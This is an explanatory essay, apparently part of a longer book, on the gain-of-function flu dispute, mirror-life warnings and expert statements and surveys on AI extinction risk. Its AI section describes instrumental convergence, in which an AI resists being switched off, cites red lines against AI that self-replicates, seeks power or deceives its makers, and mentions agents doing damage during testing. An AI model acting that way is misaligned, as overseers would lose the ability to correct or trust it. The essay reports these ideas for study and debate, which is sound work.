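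### The bird flu papers and the voluntary pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to know which genetic changes health authorities should look for in wild viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked them to hold back publication. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the board feared that the details would help someone build a weapon. Critics soon also feared that such a virus might escape by accident.

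In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and they did not concede that the work was too dangerous. They wanted time to explain its benefits. NSABB changed its advice that March, and journals had published both papers by the end of June. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013 according to the campaign group Third World Network, which notes that NIH began accepting proposals for such work again the next month. NIH published a framework for reviewing these proposals, but it did not cover research funded by others.

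Twenty-two virologists then wrote to *Science* and *Nature* proposing similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu, according to Klotz and Sylvester (2014) in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. No international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead. That December, more than 50 researchers asked the European Commission to formally evaluate the risks and benefits, according to *Scientific American*'s *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*.

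NIH, the main funder, had already taken a side. In December 2011 its director, Francis Collins, and two senior colleagues, Anthony Fauci and Gary Nabel, published "A flu risk worth taking" in the *Washington Post*. Many researchers signed letters of protest, so the virologist Wain-Hobson goes too far when he argues in *The Fauci factor* that after this article no virologist could express an opinion either way. But a young virologist who depended on NIH grants had an obvious reason to stay quiet.

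### Two statements in one month

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up at NIH, and the CDC discovered that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), initially 18 scientists and other experts, called for a halt to the creation of new "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. They suggested the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a starting point.

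Fouchier, Kawaoka and others responded within weeks as a group called Scientists for Science. They were confident that researchers could work safely with dangerous pathogens, and said that the benefits of such research are hard to weigh against the risks because they often appear unexpectedly and accumulate over years. Their statement did not mention gain-of-function studies but clearly related to them, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

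Both sides could cite true figures about accidents, because incidents were reported often but infections were rare. The Cambridge group said American laboratories were having more than two incidents a week with regulated pathogens. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* quotes federal figures for 2004 to 2010, which include 639 reports of possible releases, or nearly two a week. Only 11 of these involved an infected worker, and none of the 11 died or infected anybody else. These figures are a poor guide to the risk from a virus that spreads easily through the air, because few of the pathogens in the reports did.

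The two groups also had more in common than their statements suggested. The virologist Michael Imperiale signed both statements. He and a co-author explained why in a comment collected in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). They thought the work had important benefits but worried about its safety, and above all they wanted scientists to discuss it, as both groups had urged. Neither he nor his co-author supported a moratorium, and they described both camps as mixed. A joint statement might have said that an infected worker could start a pandemic, that nobody knew how likely this was, and that some of the research was worth doing. Nobody wrote one, so the public heard from two opposing camps.

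On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing projects to pause voluntarily. It also began a formal review of the risks and benefits. When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity met later that month, an official told the board that the summer's accidents showed the importance of laboratory safety, and that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed why scientists have to study dangerous pathogens (NSABB, 2014).

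### Two estimates, millions of times apart

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, both members of the Cambridge group, published an estimate of the accident risk in December 2014. From the record of American BSL-3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, they calculated about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 5 to 60%, depending on the virus and on how quickly anyone noticed the infection. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

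They thought that such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher figure corresponds to a virus that infects a third of the world and kills 60% of those it infects. Michael Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of their result, which was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for every year that one laboratory does the work:

0.1% × 2 million = 2,000

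0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million

Both ends of this range use the higher probability. With 0.01%, the low end would be 200. These are averages over many imagined years, in nearly all of which nobody would die.

Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory would cause a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

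Most of the gap comes from how each side applied the accident record. Lipsitch and Inglesby used it to estimate the risk at an average laboratory. Fouchier argued that his laboratory was much safer than average because it had extra barriers and trained, vaccinated staff. He had a point, since a carefully run laboratory should do better than average, and the record included work on very different germs. But he then assumed that each precaution cut the risk by a further large factor and multiplied the factors together, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. A tired or dishonest worker may break several rules on the same day, and the contaminated flu sample of 2014 left the building because of a mistake that no barrier inside could catch.

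They also disagreed about what would happen after an infection. Fouchier doubted that a virus adapted to other mammals would necessarily spread among people or remain as deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a virus made to spread between mammals might well spread between people, since that possibility was the reason for studying it. Fouchier's doubt lowers both the estimated risk and the value of the research, because experiments in other mammals are a poor guide to the next pandemic if they show little about how the virus would behave in people.

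A figure as low as Fouchier's has a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in 2010 in connection with particle colliders. The calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier missed something important, and that the true risk is then the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 1 in 10,000 a year. This possibility alone adds:

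1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

That is one pandemic in ten million years, about 3,300 times as often as Fouchier estimated. Even if he were right about every precaution, that would not justify so low an estimate.

None of this shows that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was right. It rested on a handful of infections and on computer models of how an outbreak starts. Their argument is more convincing about many laboratories than about any particular one. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already considered ten laboratories working for ten years. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infected worker is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Researchers were still trying to estimate the risk in 2026, when *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reported that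 14 laboratories were doing this kind of work on bird flu by 2017.

### Why the formal assessment did not close the gap

NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and the firm produced a report of about a thousand pages. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its main figures:

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year of an accidental pandemic | Deaths if it happens |
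|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One average laboratory | 0.01–0.1% | 2 million–1.4 billion |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory | About 0.000000003% | Not part of the estimate |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the United States | 0.002–0.1% | 4–80 million, for wild flu strains |

Gryphon's highest probability for the whole country equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest for a single laboratory, and its lowest is more than half a million times Fouchier's. Gryphon's professional assessors therefore thought that the critics had probably overstated the danger and that Fouchier had enormously understated it.

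This was useful, but it could not end the dispute. Gryphon's own range spans a factor of fifty because there were no better data on human error in these laboratories. The firm also judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, and no accident record can be used to calculate what a thief or a terrorist will do. Wain-Hobson complains that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits. The benefits were harder to assess, since virologists disagreed about whether the research could help anyone predict a pandemic at all. Even if the two sides had agreed on a figure, they would still have had to decide how much risk is tolerable, the question Adrian Kent had raised about the Brookhaven collider. Lipsitch and Galvani said that experiments endangering human life are acceptable only if no safer method would bring the same benefit. But a virologist who thinks that some knowledge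 can come only from these experiments will not accept that a safer method exists.

In May 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal panel began reviewing proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The panel reviewed very few, and for some time the government did not name its members. NSABB recommended broader rules in 2023. The government published them in May 2024 and set them to take effect a year later.

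### How COVID-19 turned it into a question of loyalty

By then few people outside virology could discuss the research without also discussing where COVID-19 came from. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning what they called conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. The zoologist Peter Daszak had organised the letter, which did not disclose that his organisation had passed the American money to the Wuhan laboratory. The letter looked like an expert consensus, but there had been no time to investigate the virus's origin, and Daszak had an interest in the answer.

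President Trump said that spring that he had seen evidence for a laboratory origin, while his administration was blaming China for the pandemic. Many of his opponents saw the idea as an excuse or a slur. In May 2021, 18 scientists, including Lipsitch, wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. By then Senator Rand Paul was accusing Fauci at televised hearings of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Fauci denied. They disagreed partly because Paul used the term for any experiment that might make a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for the narrower class that federal rules covered. In a 2023 YouGov poll, more than four in five Republicans thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory, compared with about half of Democrats.

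National loyalty made the origin of COVID-19 harder to establish. The Chinese government withheld early data and promoted the idea that the virus had come from abroad. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert panel said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but the panel could not rule out a laboratory accident without information from China.

Knowing the origin of COVID-19 would settle less about gain-of-function research than either side assumed. If the virus came from an animal market, the critics' estimates of laboratory risk would not change. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might have been a natural virus that researchers had collected, and the lesson would then concern field collection and laboratory safety. Only the escape of an altered virus would bear directly on the 2014 dispute. Partisans ignored these distinctions. In *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function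 Research*, a commentary on a conservative website, Salgado (2026) called it almost certain that scientists had made the virus and let it leak, and presented the new American policy as the answer to Fauci.

### The American ban

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". In a notice quoted on the University of Maine's *research compliance* page, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern and in other foreign countries with inadequate oversight. It said it would suspend the rest until the government had a new policy. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

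The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for any study that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and altering which species it infects. Studies that "could potentially" have such an outcome can still receive federal money if an independent board finds that they fall outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded work, though officials are to look for ways to extend it to such work.

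Under the policy, a researcher has to decide whether an experiment carries a substantial risk of a forbidden outcome or only the potential for one. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, but gives no number, and those experts' estimates had differed for years by factors of millions. The purpose statement also says that in some cases the benefits never justify the risk, while a footnote to the definition of banned research says that potential benefits should be weighed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thought the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists'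 summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until the agency has issued its own instructions and the review board is in place. The instructions were due by mid-November, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for them. NIH is also replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, and published a draft in August as *Request for Comment* (2026).

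The Cambridge group asked for a halt until someone had done a credible assessment. Twelve years later the United States has a ban on funding, but the ban did not result from the assessment that the government commissioned. The evidence about laboratory accidents changed little between 2017, when the government lifted its pause, and 2025, when it imposed another, but the politics changed a great deal.

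### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some of these are promising drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy it. Antibiotics might not work, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack it. It would have less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, but The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks* describes the fear that it could find enough food inside a human body to grow slowly and without limit. The same might happen in animals and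 crops.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published this warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They said research on mirror molecules could continue. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists had once seen a mirror organism as a long-term goal. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell and told the *New York Times* that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". The signers also included immunologists, ecologists, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, two Nobel laureates, researchers in China and India, and Inglesby, who had estimated the flu risk ten years earlier.

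The warning came unusually early, when the signers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments to create. They explained how one could cause a catastrophe and proposed a remedy, but they did not calculate the probability. Their evidence was mostly indirect, from experiments on mirror molecules and on how immune systems recognise germs, because no mirror bacterium existed to test.

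Tom Ellis, a synthetic biologist at Imperial College London, called the risks of mirror life "very speculative" at such an early stage, The Week reports. But less speculative evidence would probably require making a mirror organism. The signers responded by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make one. In 1957, defenders of nuclear testing had put it on the critics of testing.

### Meetings, and where to draw the line

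Scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and at the University of Manchester in September. The organisers planned a further meeting in Singapore for 2026. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who signed the article, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed creating mirror life was a very bad idea, according to Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*. As far as scientists know, no group is trying to create it.

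They disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. Sebastian Oehm, another signer, told Roberts in *Mirror Microbes* that mirror life is getting closer because researchers are developing many of the necessary tools for other reasons. If so, a ban on only the finished organism may apply only once the last step has become easy. Some scientists would therefore also restrict work on the larger molecular machinery that a mirror cell would need, but that machinery could also help make mirror-image drugs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 against halting such research, since a living mirror cell is still far off.

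Official measures have mostly targeted the creation of whole mirror organisms. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms as an example of making a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. As the policy is worded, the ban covers work on mirror molecules only if that work carries a substantial risk of producing such an organism. Neither measure stops a private laboratory from creating one. Others are preparing in case somebody does. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal from two British universities for detecting mirror life with polarised light. The proposers, who have not yet tested the method, call mirror life an unlikely but severe threat.

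### Why agreement came more easily

In 2024, no laboratory depended on making mirror organisms. When the flu dispute began, however, Fouchier and Kawaoka had research groups, grants and finished papers, and the director of NIH had defended the work in a newspaper. A virologist who accepted the critics' case would have been telling colleagues to give up part of their research. Most scientists who signed the mirror life article gave up only a distant ambition and could still study mirror molecules. The disagreement over where to draw the line supports this explanation, since scientists began to object where a restriction would affect work already under way.

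The difference in stakes cannot be the whole reason, though, because someone with no career in either field could reasonably support some flu experiments and oppose mirror life. Flu researchers said that their experiments might prevent a pandemic, so each side could accuse the other of endangering millions of people. Nobody has claimed a comparable benefit for a mirror bacterium. Its proposed uses, such as factories that are harder to contaminate, are modest, and other methods may work just as well.

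Mirror life has also not yet divided Americans by party or become a dispute between governments. The signers had the advantage of warning about it before there was an accident to blame on anyone.

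## Artificial intelligence: statements, surveys and a scientific report, 2014 to early 2026

The biologists who warned against mirror life were mostly giving up a distant ambition, whereas many of the researchers who warned about AI were building it, and by 2023 some ran the leading AI companies. From 2014, AI researchers tried to state the danger in open letters, survey answers and an international report. Most came to accept that it deserved serious work, but they disagreed about how likely it was, how soon it might come and what to do about it.

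### Letters before ChatGPT

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, though they gave no probability. They described machines that redesign themselves until they can outwit markets and political leaders, and complained that hardly anybody was studying the problem.

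The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, took a milder approach in January 2015. Thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed its letter asking for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Almost nobody could object to the letter, but a newspaper reader would not have learned from it what might go wrong, because the specific dangers were in an attached list of research questions.

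A second letter that July, about autonomous weapons, was much more specific. The signers thought that machines able to choose and attack targets were years away, not decades, and would be cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to get. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Yann LeCun, later the best-known sceptic of the idea that AI could cause human extinction, signed it too. Governments have discussed such a ban since then without agreeing on one.

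### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the same institute published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed, and more than 30,000 others eventually joined them. The signers raised the dangers mostly as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, take over all the jobs or eventually replace humanity.

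No leading laboratory announced a pause, and the letter's specific remedy gave critics something definite to reject. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, whose research the letter cited, replied that the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

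The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, avoided this in May 2023 by publishing a single sentence. The center wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Because the statement was just one sentence, people could agree to it whether they feared runaway machines or engineered viruses, and whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. Newspapers could print it in full. It also avoided the mistake of Einstein's committee in 1946, which had tied its facts about the bomb to the abolition of war. But the phrase "global priority" did not commit signers to anything, so the head of a company could sign and still order a larger training run. The statement also included no probability, date or explanation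 of how AI might kill people, so readers had to imagine how it might happen, often with the help of films.

### Longer statements and a call for prohibition

A smaller group of senior Chinese and Western scientists has gone into far more detail at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held since October 2023. The group includes Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on red lines under which nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

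Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the recommendations the group made in Venice later that year. States should form an international body to prepare for emergencies. Developers should have to show the authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and a model that comes close to one should trigger stricter checks. Independent funds for safety research should eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The group wrote that most experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence within decades, and that catastrophe "could arrive at any time".

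Gardels calls this the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI, and compares it to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. It was an achievement for the participants, but the organisers had invited people who already took the danger seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other AI researchers think.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and retired military commanders. No earlier AI statement had such politically varied supporters. But the statement didn't specify who would decide whether a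 consensus existed, which is hard to judge even on questions that scientists have studied for decades.

| Statement | Mechanism | Size | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Only in an attachment | None | None | More research |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Cheap autonomous weapons | A global arms race | Years, not decades | A ban |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several, posed as questions | Up to loss of control of civilisation | Immediate | A six-month pause |
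| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | None | Extinction possible | None | Make it a priority |
| Venice statement, 2024 | Loss of control or misuse | Catastrophe for everyone | Within decades, perhaps at any time | Treaties, safety checks, research funds |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Listed briefly in a preamble | Up to extinction | Companies aim for the coming decade | A conditional prohibition |

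### What the surveys asked

Signatures show how many people support a statement but not how many would refuse to sign it. Surveys can show both if enough people answer. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. Its site lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest wave, which is reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

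According to AI Impacts, the 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers about the worst outcomes. The first three questions in this table went to separate random groups and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The fourth went to nearly everyone.

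| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that they cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer, and a few very high answers raise the mean well above it. Suppose five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 17.6%. Both numbers are correct, but a headline that uses the mean makes the danger look more than three times as large as one that uses the median.

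The wording of the question also affected the answers in a way that is hard to justify. Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it. The same thing had happened in 2022. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to picture. Grace and colleagues cite related research in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

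Trends also depend on how the question is worded. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run effect fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Someone could have cited the first question to report that researchers were less worried, or the second to report that nothing had changed.

AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The details come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate), of which they analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%.

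The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median is 10% if slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher, and it can drop to 5% if slightly less than half do. With the three wordings pooled, 51% of respondents in the new survey gave at least 10%. The mean rose less and is a better guide to how far opinion moved.

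Estimates of timing were even more sensitive. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of being able to do every *occupation* by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts has never fully explained the gap. The forecasts may also have been too cautious. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals. By September 2026, people were already using it to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

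Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the 2023 questions framed the danger, and quoted critics who think speculative scenarios distract people from present harms. AI Impacts answered in an October 2025 *FAQ* that it tests questions by having people think aloud as they respond, and that it uses several wordings because answers depend on them. That is a good defence of the survey, but not of people who quote one number from it. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but nobody knows the level of concern among the 85% who did not respond.

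### Where "10%" comes from

The claim that AI experts see a 10% chance of human extinction has circulated since early 2023. In a widely watched talk that March, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from losing control of AI. The number was a median from the 2022 survey, so half the answers were at least that high. But only 162 people answered that question, and it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. People asked the general question that year gave a median of 5%.

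Journalists made similar slips with the 2023 results. IFLScience called the 5% median a mean, and Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the question about control had a median of 10%. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* covered the same results and stressed that researchers disagreed about the risks.

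Since the latest survey wave, "the median AI researcher says 10%" has been accurate for the general question, if one adds "or similarly severe disempowerment" and the date, December 2024. Other 10% figures refer to different things. The one that made headlines in September 2026 was a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

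AI systems now give this answer too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers the survey question. The researchers doubt that the responses were independent estimates, since the models had probably learned the number from published polls. A reader who checks the figure with a chatbot may therefore only get the survey result back.

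Who is asked matters more than any of this. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the general question was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These people had chosen to attend, so a high figure is unsurprising. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that a different team's survey of machine-learning researchers, run in 2019 and published in 2022, found a median of 2% on a similar question.

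### What 78% agreed to

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, was much smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came through a fellowship he belonged to.

His headline finding was that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (his tables give 77%). This is weaker than it sounds, because 43% in the same survey agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since 77% and 43% total 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. A researcher can think colleagues should worry about a danger and still think that campaigners exaggerate it.

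Field also tested whether experts knew the arguments. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both do worse if switched off, and both could use more computing power. So a capable enough machine might resist being switched off without fearing death or wanting power. Field wrote that only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, but in his data 21% was the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

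He suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing such arguments, though his evidence is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. When he had respondents read a short passage on AI risk, their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

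### What the main camps dispute

Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some think of AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others as an agent that may develop its own aims. The best-known public figures mostly fit this division, but they disagree about different parts of the warning.

Hinton and Bengio accept instrumental convergence and think the danger could arrive within years or a few decades. Hinton's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is above 50%, but he has usually told interviewers 10 to 20%, to allow for colleagues who are less worried. If many respondents adjust their answers this way, a survey counts some opinions more than once.

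LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, disputes the mechanism and the timing. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He also argues that engineers can build machines whose objectives include limits they cannot break. The argument from instrumental convergence does not assume a wish to dominate, so his point about domination does not answer it. Built-in limits would answer it, if engineers can build them. They could not when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out, because no existing method gave quantitative guarantees of safety. LeCun would reply that he means a different kind of machine, which nobody has built yet.

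In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument that the danger was far off has become weaker as the field's own forecasts have moved to earlier dates. In 2023 he accused large companies, as Marc Andreessen has, of promoting fear of extinction to hold back smaller rivals. This accusation is an objection to the proposed remedy and to those giving the warning.

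In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University dispute how fast AI will change society, and therefore what to do about it. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories must reorganise their work before they can use it. That would leave time for ordinary precautions such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They take accidents and misuse seriously but oppose drastic restrictions on who may build AI, preferring to make society more resilient. Their argument is strong for harms that require wide use, but weaker for damage a system does while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

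Bender, Gebru and others who put present harms first are mainly arguing about priorities, and the surveys give them some support. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher can rank a danger below others and still think it has a 10% chance of happening.

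At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. They accept the mechanism that worries Hinton and Bengio but consider the risk greater, and they want a worldwide ban. They decline to predict when it will happen. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, they treat the disagreement as evidence that the field is immature. They write that physicists who still argued about the basics of matter could not build a bomb, but AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them.

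They are right that disagreement among experts should not reassure anybody. But their near certainty that everyone will die is unjustified if researchers understand these systems too poorly to promise that they will be safe.

A dispute about whether AI will speed up its own development underlies all of this. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing AI research would make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were still divided. People who expect this acceleration have more reason than others to want strict rules before it starts, instead of waiting to see what happens.

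Despite these divisions, most of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority (70% in 2023 and 72% in the next wave). They split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster or slower.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a review of the science of AI safety. Bengio chaired it and led an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Bommasani counts 96 experts for the January 2025 report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The experts were asked to summarise evidence, not to recommend policies.

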